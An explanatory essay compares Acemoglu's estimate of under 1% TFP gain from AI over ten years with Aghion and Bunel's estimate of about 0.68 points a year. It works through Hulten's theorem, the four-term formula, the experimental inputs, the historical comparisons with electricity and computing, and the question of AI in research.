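# Aghion and Bunel versus Acemoglu on how much AI will raise productivity growth

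## The two forecasts and the formula they share

Productivity is what an economy produces relative to the labour and capital it uses, and over long periods its growth largely determines how fast incomes can rise. Many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise productivity but disagree about how much, and two forecasts from 2024 are central to that disagreement. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.7% at most over ten years, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replied with two much larger estimates. They got 0.68 points a year by using Acemoglu's formula with different inputs, and 0.8 to 1.3 points a year by assuming that AI will match the productivity gains of electricity or computing.

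These differences are small in any single year but add up over ten. If an economy would produce 100 units of output in the tenth year without AI, Acemoglu's extra 0.07 points of annual growth would raise that to about 100.7, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would raise it to about 107. The comparison with electricity and computing implies between 108 and 114. In *Miracle or Myth*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) put productivity growth in recent decades at 1 to 1.5% a year across the organisation's mostly rich member countries. Acemoglu's gain would be hard to detect in the statistics, while Aghion and Bunel's would raise the growth rate by roughly half or more.

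The figures 0.7 and 0.68 are easy to confuse, but 0.7 is a total for the decade and 0.68 is an amount for each year. A Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), warned readers about confusing decade totals with annual amounts when Acemoglu's first draft came out in April 2024. That draft had a ceiling of 0.71% for the decade. Acemoglu was arguing against much larger forecasts, including Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year for US productivity growth. A revision in May lowered the ceiling to 0.66%, and to 0.53% on stricter assumptions. Aghion and Bunel's note followed in June and responded to a figure of about 0.7%. The journal *Economic Policy* put Acemoglu's paper online that October, and Acemoglu lists its final publication as a 2025 issue.

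Acemoglu and Aghion have both since won the Nobel prize in economics, though not for these forecasts. Acemoglu shared the 2024 prize for studies of how institutions form and affect prosperity, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have helped us understand differences in prosperity between nations* (2024). Aghion and Peter Howitt shared half of the 2025 prize for a theory of growth in which new products drive out old ones, according to the Academy's *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025). Yet Aghion's forecast with Bunel, like Acemoglu's, counts only the gains from making existing goods and services more cheaply. Neither estimates how AI might affect research and invention.

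### Two measures of productivity

The forecasts do not all use the same measure. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises when the same inputs produce more. Labour productivity is output per hour or per worker. It rises with TFP and also when workers get more capital to work with, which economists call capital deepening. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* splits labour productivity growth into the same two parts but uses the term multifactor productivity for TFP.

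A gain in TFP therefore brings a larger gain in labour productivity, once firms have had time to invest. Suppose TFP rises by 1% and capital earns a third of all income. Output rises by 1% at once. Capital is now more productive, so firms add to it until it has grown as much as output has. The first 1% of extra capital raises output by another third of a percent, that third calls for more capital in turn, and the rounds shrink as they go:

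1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5

As a general rule, dividing a TFP gain by one minus capital's share of income gives the gain in labour productivity or GDP. The OECD economists use a multiplier of 1.5, which converts their forecast of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Acemoglu uses a capital share of 0.43, which gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.75. That converts TFP gains of 0.53% and 0.66% into GDP gains of 0.93% and 1.16% over the decade. He cautions that if capital grows faster than output, the additional GDP does not add to welfare, because people consume less to fund the investment.

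| Estimate | TFP, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu's formula | 0.68 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel, historical comparison | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The historical comparison uses labour productivity data, so its 0.8 to 1.3 points need no multiplying. Dividing them by the same two multipliers gives the TFP range in the last row. In a common unit, Aghion and Bunel's two methods agree rather well, better than 0.68 against 0.8 to 1.3 would suggest. Their estimates are still about ten times Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, also compare the two forecasts as labour productivity, at 0.1 points a year for Acemoglu and about 1 point for Aghion and Bunel.

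### Hulten's theorem

How does anyone get from a faster call-centre worker to the productivity of a whole country? Acemoglu's bridge, which Aghion and Bunel cross as well, is a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Hulten's theorem holds that a small efficiency gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by that gain times the activity's weight in GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it in one line:

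d log TFP = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

Here d log Aᵢ is the proportional efficiency gain in activity i, and λᵢ is that activity's sales divided by GDP. In Acemoglu's model the activities are tasks, which either labour or capital can perform. Together the tasks make up the economy's output, so λᵢ is task i's share of GDP.

A toy case shows why the rule works. Suppose that some group of tasks accounts for 10% of GDP and that AI makes those tasks 20% cheaper. Of every 100 dollars of resources the economy used to spend, 10 went on these tasks. Now 8 will do. The economy can produce what it produced before with 98 dollars' worth of labour and capital, and can put the other 2 to work elsewhere. In symbols, with s for the share and c for the cost saving, the cost of the old output falls from 1 to 1 − sc, and output per unit of input rises by

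1/(1 − sc) − 1 ≈ sc = 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

When tasks get cheaper, prices change, customers buy different things, and workers move between firms. Surprisingly, the sum includes none of these effects. It can leave them out because it assumes competitive markets. When nobody can influence prices, the last dollar anyone spends is worth the same in every use, so moving a few dollars from one use to another gains almost nothing. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, rightly calls the simplicity of this answer deceptive, for reasons given below.

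### The four terms

The theorem needs two numbers, the share of GDP that AI affects and the average cost saving there. Nobody observes either of them directly. Acemoglu splits each into two parts for which some evidence exists, and Aghion and Bunel write out the result as a product of four terms:

ten-year TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the share of GDP made up of tasks that AI could do or markedly speed up, regardless of cost. Many firms would lose money by using AI on these tasks, because building and running the system costs more than the labour it saves. The profitable share is the fraction of exposed tasks on which using AI pays within ten years. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of GDP that AI affects.

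The other half of the formula turns an experimental result into a cost saving. Experiments typically compare workers who have an AI tool with workers who do not, and record how much faster the first group finishes a task. This gives the labour cost saving, which is the average fall in labour cost on a task where AI is used. But a task also needs offices, computers and other capital, and the tool does not reduce those costs. So the formula multiplies the saving by the labour share, which is labour's fraction of total cost in the industries where exposed tasks are done.

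The toy case fits this form. If 20% of GDP is exposed to AI and AI is profitable to use on half of it, that gives the 10%. If AI saves a quarter of the labour cost and labour is 80% of total cost, that gives the 20%. Multiplying the four numbers again gives 2% over the decade, or 0.2 percentage points a year.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, moderate disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the result. Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's labour share of 0.57, so the whole gap comes from the other three terms. If each of those three were a little more than twice as high, the result would be ten times as high.

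The formula also implies that once every firm that can profit from AI has adopted it, productivity stays higher but growth returns to its old rate. Aghion and Bunel therefore call the rise in growth transitory. They expect a lasting rise only from the production of ideas.

### Where the theorem holds

Hulten's theorem assumes competitive markets and small changes, and neither assumption holds exactly in real economies. Where firms have market power, price no longer equals cost, so an activity's sales are an inaccurate measure of what an improvement in it is worth. Moving resources between firms then also affects productivity. Baqaee describes Belgian data in which manufacturers' unit costs fell when new suppliers appeared and rose when suppliers disappeared. Under perfect competition, this effect should be zero. Baqaee and colleagues attribute about half of Belgium's aggregate productivity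 growth between 2002 and 2018 to this turnover. Applying the theorem where its assumptions fail can make an estimate too high or too low, and this problem affects Acemoglu's estimate as much as Aghion and Bunel's.

The size of the change matters more for comparing the two forecasts. Baqaee and Farhi point out that the theorem is only a first-order approximation, because it uses the weights of activities as they stood before the change, and a big change moves those weights. In their example, global oil sales rose from about 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after a series of supply cuts, because buyers could not do without oil and paid more for it. Allowing for this growing weight nearly triples the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

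An improvement runs the same mechanism backwards. Economists call two tasks complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. If AI makes legal drafting very cheap but a lawsuit still needs a judge and a hearing, clients will not buy ten times as many lawsuits. Spending on drafting shrinks as a share of the total, and each further improvement in drafting counts for less. Baqaee and Farhi find that such effects, by giving slow-improving industries a growing weight in the economy, took 20 percentage points off the cumulative growth of US TFP between 1948 and 2014. (Between firms in one industry the effect tends to run the other way, since customers can move to whichever firm improves.)

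Recent work on AI relies heavily on this point. Filippucci, Gal and Schief model an economy in which AI helps mainly finance, computing and professional services, demand for these barely responds to price, and workers cannot move between sectors. These conditions reduce the aggregate gain. They quote an earlier paper that Aghion co-wrote, on growth being limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the great majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, include the same constraint in a task-based model of the US economy.

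How far the formula overshoots depends on whether it uses the productivity gain or the cost saving. A worker who gets 25% more done per hour needs 20% less time for each task, so a productivity gain is always larger than the cost saving it produces. Acemoglu uses the two terms interchangeably, and Aghion and Bunel enter productivity gains as labour cost savings. The difference hardly matters for small gains. The table again uses tasks worth 10% of GDP, and compares the simple product, calculated both ways, with the exact gain when the tasks keep a constant share of spending and when they are perfect complements to everything else.

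| Fall in the tasks' cost | Rise in their productivity | Share × cost saving | Share × productivity gain | Exact gain, constant spending share | Exact gain, perfect complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 2% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 5% | 10% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 900% | 9% | 90% | 26% | 9.9% |

The choice of method makes little difference in the first row, but in the last row the answers range from 9% to 90%. There, multiplying by the productivity gain gives an answer nine times too high if the tasks are perfect complements to the rest. A true cost saving cannot grow without limit, since nothing can become more than 100% cheaper.

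*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a productivity gain of 175.1% where the formula calls for a cost saving. It multiplies this by an exposed share of 19.9% and a labour share of 57%, omits the profitable share, and gets a gain of about 20% over ten years. A productivity gain of 175.1% lowers cost by about 64%, and using that figure instead gives a gain of about 7%.

Neither of the 2024 forecasts goes that far. Still, Acemoglu's four terms multiply to less than 1% of GDP and Aghion and Bunel's to almost 7%, so the approximation is more reliable for his forecast than for theirs. This doesn't show whose inputs are closer to the truth.

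## Acemoglu's case for a gain below 1% in ten years

Acemoglu fills in the four terms of the formula like this:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6%, the share of GDP that he expects AI to affect within ten years. The last two multiply to 14.4%, the average fall in the total cost of that work. Multiplying these two results gives a TFP level 0.66% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI. He warns more than once that nobody can know these inputs accurately, and presents the result as a rough estimate.

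### Which tasks count as exposed

The exposed share comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who started from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. As Acemoglu describes their method, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 classify 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities by exposure to AI, using descriptions of each. People also rated the work activities as a check on GPT-4's classifications. The narrowest measure covers only what language models could already do. Acemoglu uses a wider one, which adds what future software built on language models and image recognition might do. It scores each task at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, according to the fraction of its activities that AI could affect.

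He then sets every grade of 50% or less to zero, which leaves 4,089 exposed tasks. To turn these into a share of the economy, he groups tasks into occupations and weights each occupation by its total wages, so larger and better-paid occupations count for more. The exposed share comes to 20% of US wages, which he treats as 20% of GDP.

The 50% cut-off lowers Acemoglu's estimate. If AI can do half the work in an accountant's monthly report, the report counts as unaffected, even though half a report is a lot of work. It is reasonable to exclude tasks that AI is less likely to affect, but Acemoglu gives no particular reason for setting the cut-off at 50% rather than 25%.

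Acemoglu then excludes most of the exposed work, using an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues, made for computer vision, that AI will be profitable for only 23% of it. In a commentary for Fortune (2024), he gave examples of the work he had in mind when he put the affected share at 4.6%. Construction, cleaning and craft work involve too much contact with the physical world, and psychiatry, academia and much of entertainment depend on dealing with people. He wrote that AI could help doctors with diagnosis, but only if models became much more reliable.

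### Three experiments

For the labour cost saving, Acemoglu had three experiments to draw on, and the descriptions here follow his.

Noy and Zhang recruited people from white-collar occupations online and gave them writing tasks that take 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. The group with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, finished 40% faster and scored 18% higher on quality. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a customer service company that gave some staff an AI assistant. Those staff resolved problems about 14% faster, with no statistically significant change in quality, and the best fifth of them did not improve. Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to build a web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code, finished 55.8% faster.

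Acemoglu averages the first two results, 40% and 14%, to get 27%. He counts only changes in speed, not quality. He leaves out the programming experiment because he doubts that its result carries over to other occupations, given that the task was unusually well defined and GitHub had trained Copilot extensively for it. Including it raises the average saving to 36% and the ten-year gain to 0.89%.

His reason for dropping it is fair, though he could have applied the 55.8% to programming alone. The average of the other two is not much more reliable, because it gives press releases and customer service equal weight, and nothing suggests that each represents half of all exposed work. The formula gives a gain of 0.34% with the customer service result alone and 0.98% with the writing result alone. The choice of experiment can therefore nearly triple the estimate, but both estimates are below 1%.

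The last input, the labour share, explains why the ceiling in Acemoglu's April draft was slightly higher. With a labour share of 0.57, the formula gives the draft's figure:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

Aghion and Bunel took their 0.57 from that draft. The published paper has 0.535, because exposed tasks tend to be in industries where labour's share of cost is a little below the national average of 0.576.

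### Boiling an egg and diagnosing a cough

All three experiments tested AI on work that suits it. Acemoglu therefore divides exposed tasks into two groups, easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn. An easy-to-learn task has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between actions and outcomes. He gives the example of boiling an egg, where anyone can see whether the egg came out right and few things affect the result. "Easy" means easy to learn from outside observation, though the task may still be slow and expensive for a person to do.

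Acemoglu's example of a hard-to-learn task is finding the cause of a persistent cough and proposing a treatment. Past events may interact to produce the cough, many rare conditions could cause it, and no large, reliable dataset of correct diagnoses and cures exists. An AI system must learn mostly from what doctors did in similar cases. Without a record of which doctors were right, its developers cannot identify the best ones for it to copy, so he expects it to perform at about the level of the average doctor. He concludes that savings on such tasks will be small.

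That conclusion does not quite follow, because the formula measures cost, and a system that matched the average doctor for a few cents a case would save nearly all the labour cost of a diagnosis. Acemoglu must also claim that AI will fall short of the average for some years, or will need so much human checking that the saving disappears. He does argue that learning will be slow in hard tasks, but this is a forecast about the technology and does not follow from the definition.

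To sort the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard, a research assistant labelled verbs by hand, marking "compute" and "transcribe" as easy and "diagnose" and "testify" as hard. The assistant also labelled broader categories of work and a random sample of 500 tasks. A machine-learning model trained on these labels, and on which words tend to occur together, then estimated the probability that each task was easy. The estimate was 98% for keeping equipment service records and about 10% for interviewing credit card applicants. It was 67% for writing reports or academic papers on climate studies, which Acemoglu thinks understates the difficulty. Weighted by wages, 72.6% of exposed tasks are easy.

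He keeps the 27% saving for these and assumes 7% for the rest. The 7% is an extrapolation. Programming was very easy for AI and saved over 50%, simple writing saved 40%, and the somewhat more complex customer service work saved 14%. Hard tasks are harder still, so he halves the 14%. The average saving becomes

0.726 × 27% + 0.274 × 7% ≈ 21.5%

and the ten-year gain falls to

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.215 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0053.

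| Version | Labour cost saving | Labour share | Ten-year TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of April 2024 | 27% | 0.57 | 0.71% |
| Published paper | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% |
| With the programming experiment | 36% | 0.535 | 0.89% |
| With hard tasks | 21.5% | 0.535 | 0.53% |

The 7% saving on hard tasks is a guess, and Acemoglu calls his assumptions here speculative. But the guess has little effect on the result. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would be 0.48%, and if it saved as much on them as on easy ones, the gain would return to 0.66%.

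The definition of an easy task is more open to doubt. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, had a clear measure of success but no simple link between action and outcome. Acemoglu acknowledges in a footnote that it still outperformed people, given enough computing power. If a clear measure of success is sometimes enough, some complicated work should count as easy.

Acemoglu's GDP gains of 0.93% to 1.16% assume that capital grows only in line with output. He thinks this plausible because companies that use generative AI seem to need little new equipment of their own. If they invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, his fuller model gives 1.4% to 1.56%. That model assumes that all the investment happens within the ten years and does not raise the return investors require. The companies that supply AI, however, have been investing on a large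 scale. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), documents a sharp rise in spending on data centres, so the higher range deserves more attention now than in 2024.

### Why he calls it an upper bound

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, and hard tasks are only part of the reason. He points out that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and that small and medium-sized firms, which are slow to change, do much of the work exposed to AI. Adopting a major technology also means reorganising the business around it, which is slow and costly. He cites a prediction that productivity gains from digital technologies would not take off for at least 20 years. His calculation includes neither slow adoption nor the time and cost of reorganising.

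Acemoglu's 1.5% adoption figure dates from three years before ChatGPT, so it was already old when he used it. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is now growing rapidly, so the figure no longer describes the economy. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so his argument about slow uptake still has some force.

Cœuré (2024), one of the economists the journal invited to discuss the paper, gave another reason to expect a smaller gain. Writing as a French competition regulator in *"The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI" by Daron Acemoglu*, he called the approach "reasonable and conservative". His main worry was that a few large technology companies already controlled the data, computing power and cloud services that AI developers need. He noted that in most earlier cases, incumbents did not have this much control over a disruptive technology so early. These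 companies could lock in their customers and make it expensive to switch, and fewer businesses would then adopt AI. The four-term formula does not account for this because it assumes competitive markets.

These are all reasons for a lower number. To call 0.66% an upper bound, Acemoglu also has to address the reasons for a higher one, and he gets 0.89% himself when he uses a different choice of experiments. The 0.66% figure is an upper bound only if one accepts his inputs and his choice of which effects to count.

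### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu's model has four channels through which AI can raise productivity. The first two, both of which he counts, are taking over tasks that people do and helping people do them better. The third is improving tasks that machines already do, such as managing inventories or guarding computer networks. He sets it aside because generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. The fourth is new tasks, work that nobody could do before. His example is an electrician who gets reliable, specific advice on the spot about a fault in unfamiliar equipment. He excludes AI's effect on science, which would be additional to these four channels, because he does not expect large-scale advances within ten years.

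Leaving out new tasks is a significant choice, because Acemoglu accepts that they mattered a great deal for electricity and the internet. He gives three reasons. New tasks are hard to measure, and the exposure data do not cover them. The AI industry is focusing on automation and on making money from personal data instead. And better outcomes may need new institutions and regulation first. He thinks much larger gains are possible, but only if the industry changes direction.

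He also argues that some new tasks will do harm, and tries to put a number on it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that college students would pay an average of $53 a month to go on using TikTok or Instagram, yet would also pay $19 a month to get everyone they knew off the platform, themselves included. On those figures, every dollar of revenue comes with a net loss to users of about 36 cents. Acemoglu applies this to social media, digital advertising and spending on cyberattacks and defence, which he puts at about 2% of US GDP:

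0.02 × 0.36 ≈ 0.72%

By Acemoglu's calculation, AI could appear to add 2% to GDP while leaving people 0.72% worse off. He rightly calls the exercise very speculative, since it treats all digital advertising as if it were as harmful as TikTok, which he concedes may be unfair to search advertising. The calculation is a fair reason not to count every new task as a benefit, but it isn't evidence that few new tasks will be useful.

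His critics concentrate on these omissions. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he leaves out the most important channels, and it also questions his inputs for the ones he keeps. The journal's other discussant, Hémous (2025), is milder in *David Hémous discussion of: The simple macroeconomics of AI*, but he also asks what AI will do for innovation and for tasks that machines already perform. Acemoglu in effect replies that ten years is too short for these channels to matter much. If he is wrong, adjusting the four inputs will not fix the estimate, because the formula has no term for the missing effects.

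But a model that includes innovation can still produce a small estimate. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include innovation in their model and run three scenarios to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. All three scenarios allow for innovation, so they differ mainly in how much work AI takes over and how quickly.

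### Old models and a steady forecast

The experiments also tested tools that are now several generations old. One used GPT-3.5 and another used a descendant of GPT-3. The estimate's inputs are therefore mismatched, because the share of exposed tasks allows for software that did not yet exist, while the saving reflects what people could buy in 2022 and 2023.

Better tools would raise the labour cost saving, but that alone would have a limited effect. Even if AI did the affected tasks at no cost, a saving of 100%, the gain would be 0.046 × 0.535, or about 2.5% over ten years. That is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, well short of Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. For a larger gain, better models would also have to increase the share of GDP that AI affects above 4.6%. They probably would, since a more capable model can do more tasks and a cheaper one is profitable to use for more of them.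 Anyone who updates the saving should therefore also update the two shares.

In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). The 0.55% matches the stricter figure in his April 2024 draft, so he seems to be repeating the old estimate. In November 2026 his own research centre, the MIT Stone Center, updated its comparison tool *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which still lists his 2024 inputs.

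Acemoglu responds to the point about old models by arguing that AI models still do badly at much real work. In his view, they cannot sense the mood of a group or connect distant ideas, and most productivity studies make them look better than they are by testing easy tasks. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would take "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. He doubts that such AI is close. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* that in April 2026 Acemoglu rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would arrive within a few years.

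## Aghion and Bunel's case for a gain about ten times larger

For their historical comparison, Aghion and Bunel measure how much labour productivity growth rose when electricity and computing spread through the economy. They use no data on AI and assume that it will raise growth by as much.

| Wave | Growth before | Growth during | Rise | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.3 points | 1.4% (1933–1938) |
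| Computing, US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 0.8 points | 1.0% (2008–2017) |

The comparison grew out of work by France's Artificial Intelligence Commission, which Aghion co-chaired and which reported to President Macron in March 2024. In *The Growth and Employment Effects of AI*, presented at the San Francisco Fed a few weeks later, Aghion (2024) called one percentage point a year a conservative average of the two waves. That would be a very large change for France, where Aghion and Bunel put potential productivity growth at only 0.5% a year.

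The subtractions are correct, but the result follows from the assumption that AI is as useful as electricity, which the subtractions don't test. Aghion and Bunel also chose two waves that raised growth, and used figures for each from a place where it did so. According to LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026), Aghion says that Europe innovated little during the computing wave, so European figures for that wave would presumably have given a smaller gain.

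Aghion and Bunel then attribute the whole rise in growth to the technology. They drop 1914 to 1920 to exclude the First World War and the rebuilding after it, but Europe was still rebuilding well into the 1920s. Bergeaud, who helped compile the productivity data they use, gives a much lower figure for electricity in *L'intelligence artificielle au service de l'innovation* (2025). Bergeaud cites a 1990 study by the economic historian Paul David as finding that electrification added 0.3 to 0.4 points a year to US GDP growth between 1920 and 1950. That estimate covers a different continent and a longer period, so it doesn't refute the 1.3, but it is only about a quarter as large.

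Other reasonable choices would have raised the estimate. Growth was lower after each wave than before it, so comparing each wave with the years after it gives rises of 1.7 and 1.2 points. Using TFP instead of labour productivity raises the figure for the computing wave from 0.8 points to 1.3. *Job maker or job taker?* (Aghion 2025) reports that US TFP growth went from 0.8% a year in 1988–1995 to 2.1% in 1996–2005. The uncertainty is therefore much wider than the range of 0.8 to 1.3 suggests.

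Adding the gain to existing growth is also a problem. According to an abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme, the trend already includes the contribution of earlier information technology, such as machine learning. Generative AI raises the growth rate only if it contributes more than those older innovations did. If their contribution fades while AI's grows, part of the gain from AI only offsets that decline.

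### Thirty years from when?

Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel explain the delay with David's account of how factories adopted it. Early factories had a single central shaft, turned by water or steam, and machines had to stand in rows beside it. The first owners to buy electric power kept this layout. Each machine got its own power source only in the 1910s, with wiring and small motors. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

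Aghion and Bunel argue that AI also requires firms to reorganise. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data, began to displace systems that followed hand-written rules. With a thirty-year delay, the gains should arrive in the 2020s.

In his April 2024 talk, Aghion had used a delay of about ten years and dated the invention of machine learning to a little more than ten years earlier. By June, Aghion and Bunel had tripled the delay and moved the invention date back to match, so the gains still began in 2024. Because both numbers can be adjusted to give the same result, the rule is weak evidence that the gains begin in that year.

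Acemoglu uses much the same history to argue for a longer delay. So the two sides largely agree that there is a delay but disagree about how much of it has already passed. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a thirty-year delay would end in 2052.

Neither starting point is obviously right. The machine learning of the 1990s could sort mail and rank search results, but no law firm could have reorganised itself around those abilities as it might around a system that drafts contracts. But factories had to install wiring and motors to use electricity, while AI reaches most office workers through computers they already have. Aghion noted that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while Netflix took two and a half years. That shows how quickly people will try a new tool, though reorganising work around it requires much more.

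A ten-year forecast depends as much on when the wave starts as on how large it is. If the wave began five years late, half of it would fall outside the decade, and the average gain over the decade would drop from 0.8–1.3 percentage points a year to 0.4–0.65.

### The formula with higher inputs

Aghion and Bunel's second method keeps Acemoglu's formula and takes a range for each of three terms from published studies.

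| Term | Low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.185 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Profitable share | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Labour cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.65% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| TFP gain, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

The lowest exposed share comes from an International Labour Organization study of tasks. The two higher ones, about 60% for the United States and 68% for the United Kingdom, come from an IMF paper that looked at the abilities a job requires. Aghion and Bunel start from the 23% profitable share that Acemoglu uses, which reflects current costs. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, that share reaches about 50% within ten years, and if they halve every year, it reaches about 80%. The 40% saving is the average of all three experiments that Acemoglu considered, with customer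 service at the 25% it reached after a few months.

The baseline is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.0684,

or 6.8% over ten years and 0.68 points a year. The note prints this formula with an extra "× 10" at the end, which looks like a mistake, because turning a ten-year total into an annual figure means dividing by ten. The printed answer is still right. Multiplying by 100 converts the fraction to a percentage and dividing by ten spreads it over the years, and the two steps together amount to multiplying by ten.

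Calling 0.68 a "median estimate" is more misleading. A median is the middle of a set of results, and Aghion and Bunel have no such set. They have two extremes and one scenario that they chose. That scenario takes the saving from the top of its range and the exposed share from near the top. Using the midpoint of every range instead gives

0.4325 × 0.515 × 0.335 × 0.57 ≈ 0.043,

or 0.43 points a year. This is still about six times Acemoglu's figure, but it is well short of ten times. The bottom of their range, meanwhile, is Acemoglu's estimate almost exactly. Their note therefore doesn't show that his figure is impossible, only that it requires every input to be at or near its lowest published value.

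Comparing either result with Acemoglu's also requires matching units. The 0.68 is TFP, and converting it to labour productivity gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, inside the historical range of 0.8 to 1.3. That historical range is roughly 7 to 13 times Acemoglu's 0.10 to 0.12 in labour productivity. Comparing it with his 0.07 overstates the gap, at 11 to 19 times, because the 0.07 is TFP.

Aghion himself has confused an annual gain with a ten-year total. In *Job maker or job taker?* he wrote that gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year are "within the ballpark" of Acemoglu's. He had just given Acemoglu's GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6%, but that is the total for ten years.

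The agreement between the two methods doesn't strengthen the case much. Inputs from the published ranges can produce anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points, so some scenario was bound to match the historical figure. The agreement does show that the formula can produce a gain as large as that from computing or electricity without extreme inputs, provided that AI affects about 30% of GDP.

### Research and invention

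Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Philippe Aghion and colleagues see great potential for AI to boost productivity*, call 0.68 a lower bound because it leaves out the production of ideas. It does leave that out, but the label is questionable because the same formula gives as little as 0.07 with their own inputs. Acemoglu calls his figure an upper bound, and the two labels cannot both be right.

The argument goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, where Aghion, Jones and Jones proposed that AI may change how people create new ideas as well as how they make existing goods. Unlike cheaper production, a better way to do research could bring more new products and methods every year, so that growth stays higher.

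Aghion and Bunel compare AI with calculus, which transformed physics, and with better glass polishing, which led to microscopes and the discovery of germs. Their modern examples are AlphaFold and GNoME, an AI system that proposes new materials. They add that proposing several million materials is not enough, because somebody still has to make and test them.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, argue that generative AI has features of two kinds of innovation that can raise growth for longer. One is a general-purpose technology, which spreads to many industries and prompts further inventions there. The other is an invention that improves inventing itself, such as the microscope.

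Even so, the effect may not last. If each discovery makes the next one harder, a single improvement in research methods raises growth only temporarily, and AI would have to keep improving to sustain the increase. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) recounts the disagreement among economists about whether ideas are getting harder to find. According to the LSE report of his lecture, Aghion says they are harder to find within each field "but not overall".

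In 2024 Aghion and Bunel thought this effect too difficult to quantify, and in July 2025 Aghion still thought it too early to say how large AI's full impact would be. He began to give numbers in 2026. In June he told an investment forum that AI would add 0.7 points a year for ten years and another 0.3 to 0.4 points "forever" (Lin, *Nobel Laureate Aghion steps into the ring*, 2026). Days later in Barcelona he put the lasting part at 0.3 points (Ara, *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage*, 2026). By September he had raised it to at least 0.4, in a speech to a Shanghai conference (Caixin, *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI's Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion*, 2026). Adding 0.4 to 0.68 gives 1.08 points a year.

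The source of the 0.4 is unclear. 紫牛新闻's long Chinese account of the Shanghai speech, *诺奖得主阿吉翁外滩演讲：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点，超过IT革命* (2026), attributes the 0.68 to Aghion's research with colleagues but cites no study or method for the 0.4. Until he publishes a derivation, the 1.08 is the sum of a calculated figure (0.68) and an informed guess (0.4).

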